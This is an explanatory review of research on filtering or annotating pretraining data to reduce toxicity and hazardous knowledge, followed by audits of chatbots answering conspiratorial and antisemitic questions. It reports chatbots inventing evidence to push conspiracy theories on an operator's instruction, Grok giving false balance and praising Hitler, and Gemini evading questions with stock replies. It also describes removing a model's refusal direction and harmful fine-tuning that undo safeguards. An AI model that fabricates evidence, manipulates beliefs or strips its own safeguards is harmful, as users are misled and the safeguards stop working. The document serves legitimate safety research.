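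The best time to start depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest models, both before and after post-training. After further training on mathematics, 20% was best. With SafeBeam, starting from the beginning was best, presumably because the model had more time to learn what the tag meant. But when the researchers attacked the models with GCG, later starts did better with SafeBeam, and timing made little difference without it.

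The model trained only on safe pages was the least safe base model under ordinary sampling, which agrees with the result of Maini and colleagues. This agreement is weaker evidence than an independent replication because the two teams share members and used the same data.

Safe-only training may also have reduced the model's factual knowledge. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the safe-only model answered 6.0% of questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model that received the extra material from the start. On other tests the differences were small, and each model did better on some. The TriviaQA result deserves more attention than the average across all tests, which fell only from 37.2% to 36.1%, because a chatbot needs facts to answer a conspiracy theorist.

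Starting earlier also gives a model more of the safer material, so the experiment changes both timing and quantity. Sam and colleagues reply that more material did not consistently make models safer. This rules out quantity as the whole explanation, but quantity and timing could still have opposing effects. A cleaner test would give every model the same amount of safer material and vary only when training on it begins.

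### Comments from the assistant in the training text

Minder and colleagues left the text of harmful pages unchanged and inserted comments in the voice of the assistant they wanted. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, dignity and harm. They then gave a language model each selected page up to a random point, and it generated a short first-person reflection based on the constitution. The model in training learned to predict both the page and the reflection. It couldn't use the reflection to predict the rest of the page, so the reflection didn't interfere with how it learned the page itself.

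The researchers scored their corpus with the classifier from *Safety Pretraining* and counted pages scoring 3 or more as harmful. These pages made up 5.5% of the tokens. The researchers added reflections to all of them and to an equally large sample of harmless pages, so that the assistant's voice would not appear only next to harmful text. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and added about 0.55% to the corpus.

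The researchers compared five models trained on unfiltered, filtered or annotated text. They trained one on the unfiltered corpus and another with learning switched off on the harmful pages. The other three learned from text annotated with reflections, one throughout pretraining, one only in its final stage, and one with both treatments. All five then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, with answers written in the assistant's voice.

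Minder and colleagues used 678 multiple-choice questions to test how well the models followed the constitution. Guessing would score 25%. At 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the model with reflections throughout scored 66.7%, and the unfiltered model scored 55.2%. At 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the scores were 37% with reflections, 30% with filtering and 26% with neither. The filtered model's four-point lead over the unfiltered one is small enough to be due to chance.

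Models this small choose the first option about 95% of the time, so the researchers compared the answers' probabilities across different orders. The scores show which ready-made answer a model favours, but the model may write something else when a user asks an open question.

In a second test, on moral dilemmas for an AI system, the larger model with reflections throughout chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the unfiltered model. For the smaller models, the difference was only two points. The larger models with reflections from the start also prioritized truthfulness and justice, while the filtered and unfiltered models prioritized learning and creativity, so removing harmful pages evidently did not teach the model the values in the constitution.

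All the models with reflections resisted attacks better than the filtered and unfiltered ones, and adding reflections only in the final stage was enough. The size of the benefit depends heavily on the test. A preliminary post, also titled *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reported that reflections cut attack success at 1.7 billion parameters by 63%, to 1.7%. In the later paper, which uses harder tests, attack success for the five models of that size ranges from 13.9% to 19.4%, so reflections reduced it by at most 28%.

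Post-training made a larger difference than that. When the researchers replaced answers in the assistant's voice with ordinary ones, attack success for the smaller models rose to between 35.1% and 43.7%. The benefits of reflections also depended on the matching answers. Most of the final gap on the constitution questions between the larger model with reflections and the unfiltered model appeared after post-training. Before post-training, they scored 52.1% and 49.3%.

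Reflections also did not protect refusals from later training. After the researchers trained the models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Models with reflections from the start had no clear advantage. This fits poorly with Maini and colleagues' claim that safer pretraining preserves refusals, although their corpus contained explicit refusals and this one contained mainly reflections. Adding 3,000 safety examples to the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2%, and doing so takes much less compute than pretraining a new model.

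Another experiment exposes a weakness in the argument for sharper concepts. Minder and colleagues removed the internal direction associated with refusals, which anyone can do to a model whose parameters are public. All the models became easy to misuse, and those with reflections lost the most protection. The researchers suggest that a model with a clearer picture of harmful behaviour may also be easier to manipulate. The separation that helps developers steer a model away from abuse could also help others reverse that steering.

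Some evidence suggests that the harmful pages themselves are useful. In another test at the smaller size, a model learned from the reflections but not from the harmful pages they commented on. It did about as well on the constitution questions as the unfiltered model, so the reflections lost most of their benefit. Replacing the reflections with summaries had a similar effect, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gain. But all these scores are close together and near chance, and the researchers did not report the same test on the larger model.

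The filtered model is a weak test of filtering because the classifier made so many mistakes. Minder and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to check 975 pages that the classifier had given the worst score. It rated only 2.7% as severe and 61% as harmless or nearly so. The mistakes included source code, chemical safety sheets and website registration records. The audit covered only flagged pages, so it doesn't measure how much harmful text the filter missed. A better classifier could remove far fewer harmless pages and might catch more of the harmful ones, so filtering with it could have quite different effects.

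## What removing text achieves with the methods of 2025 and 2026

The experiments that favour keeping toxic text mostly compared it with crude filtering. Other researchers have found more precise ways to remove text or cancel its effect. Their best results concern technical knowledge, and it is uncertain how far they apply to abuse or conspiracy theories.

### Finding the text that makes a model toxic

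A toxicity filter removes text that looks toxic, which may not be the text that teaches a model to write abuse. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) looked for the text that teaches abuse using influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a piece of training text were given slightly more weight.

Deleting the documents that seemed to contribute most to toxic output achieved little. The researchers trained a small Pythia model on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, removed those documents, and trained the model again. Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by a third but made perplexity 21% worse.

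Even a toxic document consists mostly of ordinary words, so the researchers switched to scoring single tokens:

score of a token = (g_toxic − g_harmless) · H⁻¹u

Here u is the push that training on the token gives to the model's parameters. Moving the parameters in the direction g_toxic makes a set of toxic texts more likely, and g_harmless is the same for harmless texts. H⁻¹ corrects for differences in how sharply the training loss responds to each parameter. A high score means that training on the token favours toxic text over harmless text.

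IF-Guide selects up to 2% of the tokens, including the immediate neighbours of high-scoring ones. It leaves them in the corpus but reverses their sign in the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(ordinary token) + Σ log p(selected token)

The model lowers this loss by making ordinary tokens more likely and selected tokens less likely.

The table compares this method with filtering and with preference training (DPO) for a Pythia model with a billion parameters. The toxicity columns give the share of RealToxicityPrompts openings for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. The first of these columns uses Detoxify to detect toxicity, and the second uses a classifier trained to detect implicit toxicity such as stereotyping.

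| Method | Toxic (Detoxify) | Toxic (implicit) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 56.3% | 18.7 |
| Word filter | 44.8% | 45.5% | 18.5 |
| Classifier filter | 35.7% | 41.0% | 18.6 |
| Preference training | 43.3% | 40.6% | 19.1 |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 23.0% | 22.2 |

Ordinary filtering did fairly well in this experiment. The researchers replaced the removed documents with clean ones, so the filtered models trained on as much text as the unfiltered one. The classifier filter reduced toxicity by about 40% as measured by Detoxify, without worsening perplexity. However, the researchers had also used Detoxify to choose which documents to remove, and the reduction was only 27% when measured by the other classifier.

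IF-Guide's lead also depends on the classifier, because Detoxify selected the toxic texts that define g_toxic. IF-Guide's rate was less than a fifth of the classifier filter's on Detoxify's scores, but more than half of it on the implicit-toxicity scores. IF-Guide also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Coalson and colleagues attribute this to the small training corpus and expect a smaller loss in models trained on more text.

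IF-Guide probably does not keep a model from learning about toxicity, although its developers designed it to. They found that a model trained with it gave toxic words almost no probability in any layer, whereas an ordinary model and one with preference training began to favour them about halfway through their layers. But when they estimated the direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes toxic openings from harmless ones, and subtracted it, the model wrote toxic text for practically every opening. It had evidently learned a good deal about toxic text, and IF-Guide had trained it to avoid using what it had learned. This result fits the argument for keeping toxic text in the corpus at least as well as the argument for removing it.

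Coalson and colleagues also applied the same penalty while fine-tuning finished base models. The share of openings that led to toxic text fell to between a quarter and an eighth of its earlier level, and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%. For a developer who already has a base model, this is a better option than training a new one. All the tests used base models with at most 2.8 billion parameters, and none involved a conversation.

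### Rewriting hateful sentences

Another way to remove toxicity is to reword the toxic parts of a text and keep the rest. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use one language model to rewrite hateful text and a smaller one, which they trained on hate speech, to identify words to avoid. At each step, the method compares the two models' predictions and lowers the scores of the tokens that the smaller model predicts most strongly. It lowers them further when the predictions differ more.

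The method produces several versions of each text and keeps the one with the highest value of

½ × (1 − toxicity) + ½ × similarity to the original

A version with a toxicity of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.90, higher than the 0.85 for a version with no toxicity and a similarity of 0.7.

Shao and colleagues rewrote a hate-speech dataset in this way and fine-tuned four base models on the result. They had the models continue statements from ToxiGen and counted how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. For the largest version of GPT-2, the rate fell from 54% to 18% on the kinds of prejudice that the rewritten dataset covered, and from 40% to 19% on prejudice about disability, which it did not cover. (The 42% that the paper's abstract gives as the starting rate was the score of the best rival methods.) For the other three models, which have about seven billion parameters each,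 the rate on the covered kinds fell from between 59% and 79% to between 13% and 16%.

The models also wrote less fluently and with less variety. The perplexity of GPT-2's continuations rose from 17.5 to 21.5, and LLaMA 2's from 7.5 to 18.4. A measure of how many different three-word sequences GPT-2 used fell by half. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the output can become template-like, so some of the reduction in toxicity may come from models repeating safe phrases.

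The paper presents the method as a way to clean a pretraining corpus, but its experiments don't test what would happen if insults had never been in the corpus. Every model had already learned from unfiltered web text before it was trained on the rewritten sentences. The results show only that a base model becomes less toxic after further training on civil sentences about groups that people often insult.

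Rewriting that preserves meaning also works poorly when the meaning itself is harmful. A civil paraphrase of "immigrants are thieves" still accuses immigrants of stealing, but Detoxify would probably give it a low toxicity score. A conspiracy theory could go through the process almost unchanged. Maini and colleagues' rewriting, which turned a harmful page into a lesson about the harm, suits such material better because it changes what the text argues.

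### Removing a technical subject

The best evidence for removal comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted a model that anyone could download but that lacked knowledge of certain hazardous topics in biology. Their filter first checks each document for technical terms from a list, and more than 90% of documents pass at this step. A document with at least two of the terms goes to a classifier or, in the stricter version, is removed without further review. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

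The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models scored near chance on one test of the removed subject and matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within several hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid a safeguard that the researchers had added to an unfiltered model.

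Filtered models still answered well when a question came with a passage that contained the answer. Retrieval can therefore undo much of what filtering achieves.

Anthropic found a smaller effect in a similar experiment. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that a filter cut accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed 33% of the model's small advantage over chance. Performance on tests of harmless abilities did not fall significantly.

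Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test score can be a poor guide to its value as a filter. Their most accurate classifier reached an F1 of 0.96 on test documents written by a language model. But when they used it to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged in the real corpus, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than a model trained without filtering. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

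### Knowledge and propensity

These results seem to contradict those of Li and colleagues and of Maini and colleagues, whose models were sometimes easier to attack after filtering. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of Maini's filtered models and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

They suggest the difference depends on what the filter removes. A technical fact is precise and appears in only a small part of the corpus, so a model trained without those documents can't work it out from the rest. Writing abuse or trying to comply with a harmful request is a tendency that requires no precise knowledge. A model can learn it from many kinds of text, and a user can bring it out with a few examples.

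O'Brien and colleagues call this speculation, and the experiments behind it differ in model size and type of test as well as subject. Maini's models were about a quarter of the size, and the tests measured whether they complied with requests rather than whether they knew the answers. Filtering does make base models less toxic, as both Longpre and colleagues and Coalson and colleagues found. The claim is only that it apparently fails to provide protection that survives further training. There was already a hint of this in the 2020 *Recipes* experiments, where one filter's advantage disappeared after fine-tuning.

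Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, suggest why the two cases might differ. They removed medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed single tokens rather than whole documents, so a news report with two sentences about a disease lost only those sentences. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In a stricter version, a placeholder replaced them.

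Filtering tokens reduced medical knowledge as much as filtering documents did, but did less damage to the neighbouring subject of biology. The effect grew with model size. The largest model trained with the strict version of token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about a 30th.

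Rathi and Radford then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer others. Although it knew no medicine, the strict version refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. Longpre's filtered models, by contrast, were bad at recognising toxicity. The document-filtered model did badly compared with the strict version, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

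Their explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That works for medicine, whose vocabulary has largely disappeared from the training text, but not for toxicity, because a filtered model was still trained on nearly all the words in an insult, just in other combinations. It fits this explanation that the filtered models could recognise that a text was about medicine but were poor at telling one medical field from another, such as neurology from infectious disease.

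### Adding good examples instead

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared removing bad examples with adding good ones. They studied text about AI systems, including science fiction about hostile machines, rather than abusive text. They wanted to know whether training a model on text about AI systems deceiving people makes it more likely to choose deception when it plays an AI assistant.

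The researchers used the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* as a baseline and trained three others of the same size. For one, a word filter removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining documents. For the other two, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems face difficult situations and behave badly for one model and well for the other. All the models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, divided into a set that the artificial documents covered and a set that they did not.

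| Training text | Bad choices, covered scenarios | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more, even in scenarios that those examples did not cover. Adding them to the filtered corpus gave about the same result as adding them to the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues note that their good examples often describe an AI system considering the bad action and rejecting it, while the filtered model had read almost nothing about such choices. Guessing would produce 50% bad choices, so the unfiltered model may have had no strong preference.

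The advantage of good examples lasted through identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with added good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Oddly, the model with added bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one after post-training, which resembles what Li and colleagues found with 4chan posts. Adding good examples lowered scores on general tests by two to four percentage points on average, and it did not prevent emergent misalignment after harmful fine-tuning.

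### Where conspiracy theories fall

None of these experiments removed a conspiracy theory from a corpus and then asked the resulting model about it, so any conclusion about conspiracy theories is an inference from work on other subjects.

A conspiracy theory involves both knowledge and propensity. The knowledge consists of names, dates and supposed evidence, which a model can recite only if they appeared in text it has processed. The propensity is a readiness to endorse the theory, which a model can do by agreeing with a user even if it has learned no facts about the subject.

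If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering should work best on an obscure theory that only a few forums discuss. A model that wasn't trained on those forums is unlikely to produce the theory unprompted. Famous theories are harder to filter because they appear in so many kinds of text. Novels, news reports, jokes and encyclopaedia articles all describe the claim that the moon landings were faked, for example. Removing everything that mentions it would also remove the rebuttals, and could easily delete more useful text than harmful text.

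Removing only the pages that promote a conspiracy theory requires a classifier that can identify them accurately. The classifier that Mendu and colleagues built for this kind of work missed many such pages, and Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made their filter much less effective. A stricter threshold partly made up for these errors in larger models, but the models then learned everything else somewhat less well.

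Even if a filter keeps a conspiracy theory out of the training data, a user can still explain the theory to the chatbot and ask whether it makes sense. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could use a passage about a subject missing from their training data, so this chatbot could presumably follow the user's account and repeat it. It could use the ordinary history of the event to dispute the theory if the filter left that history in the corpus. If the filter removed the whole subject, the chatbot would have only the user's version and no information to counter a tendency to agree. Retrieving a page from a conspiracy site would create the same problem.

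Based on the refusal experiment, a developer might partly address this by training a filtered chatbot to admit that it knows nothing about a subject, which is better than endorsing a false claim about it. But Rathi and Radford's models relied on unfamiliar vocabulary, and most conspiracy theories use the same words as the true account. A chatbot trained this way might well refuse a sincere question about the Apollo photographs along with the claim that a studio made them. It also could not explain what is wrong with the theory to a user who half believes it and wants to know.

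For well-known conspiracy theories, adding accurate text, as Levy and colleagues suggested, looks more promising than removing text. The closest equivalent to Tice and colleagues' documents would be examples in which an assistant is told a theory, explains why people find it convincing and gives the evidence against it. These examples would teach a model both the facts and how to use them in its answers, though it might still fail on a theory that appeared after its training ended.

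## How deployed chatbots answer conspiratorial and antisemitic questions, 2025 and 2026

Most of the models in these pretraining experiments were small, and the public never used them. The answers of a chatbot on the market depend on its web training text, any filtering the developer applied, post-training, an operator's instructions and often a search engine. Outsiders can inspect few of these, so researchers test the finished product by asking it about conspiracy theories.

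### Curious questions about nine theories

In November 2024, for *Just Asking Questions* (2025), FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues put scripted questions to seven chat systems: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4 Mini, Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Perplexity, xAI's Grok-2 Mini, and Grok-2 Mini in its joking "Fun Mode". The researchers wrote as a "casually curious" person who has heard a rumour and wants to know more. Some questions were neutral, such as why people think the attempt on Donald Trump's life was staged. Others were worded as if the theory were true, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?"

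Five of the nine theories were well known:

- the government sprays harmful "chemtrails" from aircraft;
- someone other than Lee Harvey Oswald was behind the Kennedy assassination;
- the US government carried out or allowed the September 11 attacks;
- Barack Obama was born in Kenya;
- a global plot aims at a "Great Replacement" of white populations.

The other four conspiracy theories had appeared within the previous few months. They were that Democrats created Hurricane Milton, that Haitian immigrants were eating people's pets, that Trump staged the attempt on his life, and that he or his advisers rigged the 2024 election.

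Two researchers checked each answer for ten behaviors, such as giving facts against the conspiracy theory, citing reliable sources, avoiding the question, encouraging the user to look further into the theory, or treating the theory as equal to the established account. They agreed well on most of the ten and least well on whether an answer expressed disapproval.

Most answers described the theory, called it a conspiracy theory and gave facts against it. Perplexity, which searches the web before answering, did this most consistently and pointed to reliable sources most often. Copilot usually gave the facts but not the sources, and ChatGPT 3.5 did the reverse.

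Gemini avoided about 40% of the questions. It responded to 36 questions, many of them political, with one of three nearly identical stock replies that suggested a Google search instead. The full set held roughly 630 answers, or 90 per system.

Both versions of Grok often treated a conspiracy theory and the established account as equally credible, and Fun Mode also joked about the theories. When the researchers asked whether Trump had rigged the election, it replied that the truth "remains elusive". When questions presented the September 11 attacks as an inside job, Grok claimed to have debunked the idea and then listed websites that promote it, noting that experts dispute their claims.

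### Why some theories got weaker rebuttals

Nearly every system answered questions about the Kennedy assassination differently from the rest. These answers were mostly non-committal, and some recommended books and documentaries that encourage conspiratorial thinking. FitzGerald and colleagues consider this a weakness, because people who believe one conspiracy theory are more likely to believe others. But they acknowledge that many questions about the assassination are still open, so an answer that leaves room for doubt may be accurate. The coding doesn't distinguish justified doubt from evasion.

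Rebuttals were also less common for the claims that Trump had staged the attempt on his life or rigged the election. The chatbots expressed disapproval most often when a theory attacked a group of people, as the Great Replacement and the rumour about Haitians do. On the claim that Israel was involved in the September 11 attacks, even Fun Mode did not present both sides as equal.

FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that companies build safeguards topic by topic, with special attention to racism and national traumas. Gemini's stock replies are good evidence of a deliberate rule, because a model that composed each answer freely would be unlikely to repeat itself so closely. For the other systems, the training text could explain much of the pattern. Journalists and engineers have spent two decades rebutting theories about September 11, while almost nobody had yet examined the claims about an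 election held the month the chatbots were tested. Sixty years of writing about Kennedy's death include a lot of speculation, so a chatbot with no special rule for any of these subjects might still answer best on September 11.

Leading questions made surprisingly little difference. The systems gave facts against the theory in 78% of answers to leading questions and 73% of answers to neutral ones. GPT-3 had answered "Who really caused 9/11?" by blaming the US government, so post-training has probably made chatbots less willing to accept what a question implies. But the researchers asked no follow-up questions, and a persistent user might have got different answers.

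The tested products have since changed. ChatGPT 3.5 was already old in November 2024, and xAI removed the Fun Mode switch the following month. The audit is therefore more useful as evidence that chatbots can differ widely on the same question than as a guide to which one to use now.

### Conspiratorial attitudes on a questionnaire

Psychologists use questionnaires to measure a person's general tendency to believe in conspiracies, and researchers can give the same questionnaires to a model. In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025) had four open models rate their agreement with 126 statements from four such questionnaires on a scale from 1 to 5. The models had between 24 and 32 billion parameters, and one was a version of Google's Gemma 3 without its safeguards.

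The models' agreement averaged 3.8 for statements that the truth is hidden from the public, 3.4 for statements that nothing happens by coincidence and 2.2 for statements about UFOs. People in an earlier survey gave fairly similar answers about hidden truths, but the models agreed more than people did (3.8 against 2.9) that seemingly unconnected events are often the result of secret activities. The Gemma model without safeguards agreed with conspiratorial statements more than the other models did.

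The researchers then added a list of conspiratorial beliefs to the prompt. Average agreement rose above 4.5 on every conspiratorial theme, while answers to unrelated control questions hardly changed. Corso and colleagues point out that adopting a belief profile on request is ordinary instruction-following, but they are concerned that the models did so without the refusals that openly racist requests tend to trigger.

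A model's score on such a questionnaire is weak evidence of how it answers users. Many of the statements are vague enough for a sensible person to accept. For example, someone can agree that politicians usually conceal the true motives for their decisions without doubting the moon landings. The models agreed least with the statements about UFOs, the only theme that concerns a specific belief. The method also has a model predict how a person would respond, so a high score could reflect a reasonable guess about people.

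Corso and colleagues gave models only the questionnaire. A direct test would also give the same models questions like those in *Just Asking Questions* and check whether the models with higher questionnaire scores rebut fewer conspiracy theories.

### Rewriting a conspiratorial text

Users also ask chatbots for help with texts. Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025) used such requests in *CONSPIRED* to test whether models object to conspiratorial reasoning. They collected 1,974 excerpts from conspiracy articles and labelled the habits of thought in each, such as assuming that the plotters have evil motives or treating contrary evidence as part of the plot.

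They then asked six models to rewrite 50 of the excerpts "to sound more journalistic" and, for comparison, to do the same with 50 claims on similar subjects that fact-checkers had already refuted. The models complied without objection for 40.3% of the excerpts but only 19.7% of the refuted claims. Otherwise, they refused, or engaged with the text but warned that it was false or problematic.

The six models differed widely in how often they refused. DeepSeek-R1 refused to rewrite 48% of the refuted claims but only 2% of the excerpts. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 48% of the claims and 44% of the excerpts. GPT-4o refused only three of the 50 excerpts.

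Bates and colleagues conclude that safety training teaches models to recognise known false claims but not conspiratorial reasoning. They acknowledge that their comparison has a serious weakness, because the excerpts were 80 to 120 words long, while each refuted claim was a single sentence. A long passage looks much more like an ordinary editing job, and its claims are harder to pick out. They argue that length alone can't explain why DeepSeek-R1 treated the two sets so differently and Claude did not. That is true, but some models may be more sensitive to length than others.

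A second result, which doesn't depend on that comparison, is that Claude Sonnet 4 refused to rewrite 44% of the excerpts and GPT-4o only 6%, although the two were about equally good at labelling the habits of thought in an excerpt. A model that can recognise conspiratorial reasoning may still reproduce it on request, which fits O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and propensity.

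The user receives a conspiracy theory in the style of a news report, ready to publish. An editor may have good reasons to ask for this, and rewriting a text is not the same as endorsing it. When GPT-4o was later asked to rewrite the whole collection, it refused 10.3% of the excerpts. Only two of the six habits, assuming evil motives and dismissing contrary evidence, were associated with refusal.

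### The Anti-Defamation League's scores

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, published tests of chatbots in March 2025 and January 2026. In the first, ADL's *Anti-Jewish and Anti-Israel Bias Found in Leading AI Models* (2025) reported bias and misinformation in GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The full report, ADL's *Generating Hate*, singled out Meta's Llama. Llama's problems included answers about the Great Replacement, according to a summary in Jewish Virtual Library's *ADL Report* (2025). GPT and Claude showed particular bias against Israel, and GPT scored lowest on questions about the war between Israel and Hamas.

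The second test was broader. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 conversations on 37 subjects, which researchers held between August and October 2025. They used survey questions, open-ended prompts, conversations with several steps, requests to summarise documents, and images. People and AI models both graded the answers. The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* gives the overall scores out of 100:

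| Chatbot | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude | 80 |
| ChatGPT | 57 |
| DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini | 49 |
| Llama | 31 |
| Grok | 21 |

A chatbot gets credit for recognising a hateful claim and arguing against it, and less credit for just refusing to answer. A chatbot that changed the subject whenever someone mentioned Jews would never write anything antisemitic, but it would still score poorly. The overall scores don't distinguish between a chatbot that often endorses hateful claims and one that often fails to answer them, so Grok's score of 21 does not mean that 79% of its answers were antisemitic.

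On average, the models did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries. Some summaries presented arguments that Jews control the financial system, without a counterargument or any indication that the theory is harmful. A survey alone would have made these models look better than they were, which is further reason to distrust questionnaires for predicting a chatbot's behaviour. The results also agree with what Bates and colleagues found when they asked models to rewrite text.

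ADL decided what counted as bias. Its first category covered old accusations against Jews and Holocaust denial, its second covered hostility to Zionists or Zionism, and its third covered extremism across the political spectrum. People disagree strongly about when opposition to Zionism is prejudice, so they would disagree about how to grade some answers in the second category. The overall score combines all three categories. The models tended to do best on the old accusations, where the right answer is least disputed.

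The two ADL tests don't show whether chatbots improved during 2025, because they covered different models and tasks. Claude drew criticism for bias against Israel in the first test but scored highest in the second. Grok's low score is consistent with its public praise of Hitler in July 2025, a month before the second test began.

### Chatbots told to promote a theory

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans to test how well a chatbot could spread a conspiracy theory if its operator wanted it to. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again.

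The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. The third added an instruction to always use accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, participants talked to one of four newer models, and the prompt explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence. A separate AI system with web access checked the chatbots' factual claims.

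| Chatbot | Change in belief when told to argue for | Change in belief when told to argue against | False claims when told to argue for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
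| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – | 3.6% |

GPT-4o could raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it could lower it. Its standard safeguards made almost no difference, and it argued for the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them. One participant who suspected that the government sprays chemtrails to control behaviour went from 49% to 99% confidence after the standard version of GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

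Large changes were more common among people who heard arguments against their theory. In the first experiment, 16% of them moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour.

The instruction to be accurate cut the average increase in belief by roughly two thirds and left the arguments against theories about as effective as before. In about 15% of conversations, the chatbot did not argue for the theory as instructed. It often began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. Even where it did argue for the theory, it raised belief only 64% as much as the standard version did.

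Even when accurate, the chatbot could still do harm by picking out suspicious but true details and omitting the context that explains them. A fact-checker who examined each sentence on its own would find little to correct. The instruction is therefore a limited safeguard, and an operator who wants to mislead people would leave it out.

Without any such instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, even though the prompt allowed it to make things up. It argued for the theory in only 21.4% of conversations. The other three newer models argued for it as instructed in 88% to 97% of conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 did so most often, although earlier Claude models had refused the most excerpts of any model Bates and colleagues describe in detail and had received the ADL's highest score. Those results come from different versions and different tests, and a chatbot that answers a curious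 user well may still promote a theory when its operator tells it to.

All participants in the experiments started out unsure, so the results may not apply to firm believers or firm sceptics. The researchers measured belief right after the conversation and then, for ethical reasons, corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, this correction brought belief 5.8 points below where it had started. A real propagandist would offer no correction, and the experiments don't show how long the increase in belief would have lasted without one.

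The fourth experiment also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against a theory cut the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory changed willingness to post much less, even where they had changed belief considerably. The participants did not publish anything, but the result suggests that some people who come to believe a theory would hesitate to spread it.

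### Chatbots sold as unfiltered

Some sellers advertise a lack of safeguards. The marketing for Uncensored AI, for example, describes it as unfiltered. The experiments with GPT-4o suggest that an operator who wants to spread conspiracy theories may gain little from such a product, because the standard model was already willing to argue for them, though GPT-5.2 was not.

Removing safeguards could matter more when a user asks a question without telling the chatbot which side to take. The Gemma model without safeguards agreed most readily with the statements in Corso and colleagues' questionnaire, which offers some support for this. But a questionnaire is weak evidence of how a model behaves in conversation, and calling a product unfiltered doesn't establish which safeguards it lacks. The product's base model may also have been trained on filtered text, and its operator may have added instructions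 that make it more provocative. An audit would have to compare the product with the ordinary version of the same model on the same questions.

### Arguing against a theory

Chatbots can also weaken people's existing belief in conspiracy theories. FitzGerald and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in particular conspiracy theories by around 20%, an effect that lasted more than two months.

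ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* tested whether talking with a chatbot weakens beliefs that people may hold out of prejudice. ADL-supported researchers recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory. One group discussed their belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to debunk it. A second group talked to the chatbot about working from home, and a third only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

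Belief fell substantially after the debunking conversation compared with the control groups. People who began with an unfavourable view of Jews also came to see them more favourably. The experiment is useful for judging chatbots because one group got a warning without any arguments, which resembles a refusal that merely calls a question hateful. The result gives some support to scoring a rebuttal above a bare refusal.

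### Theories about events still unfolding

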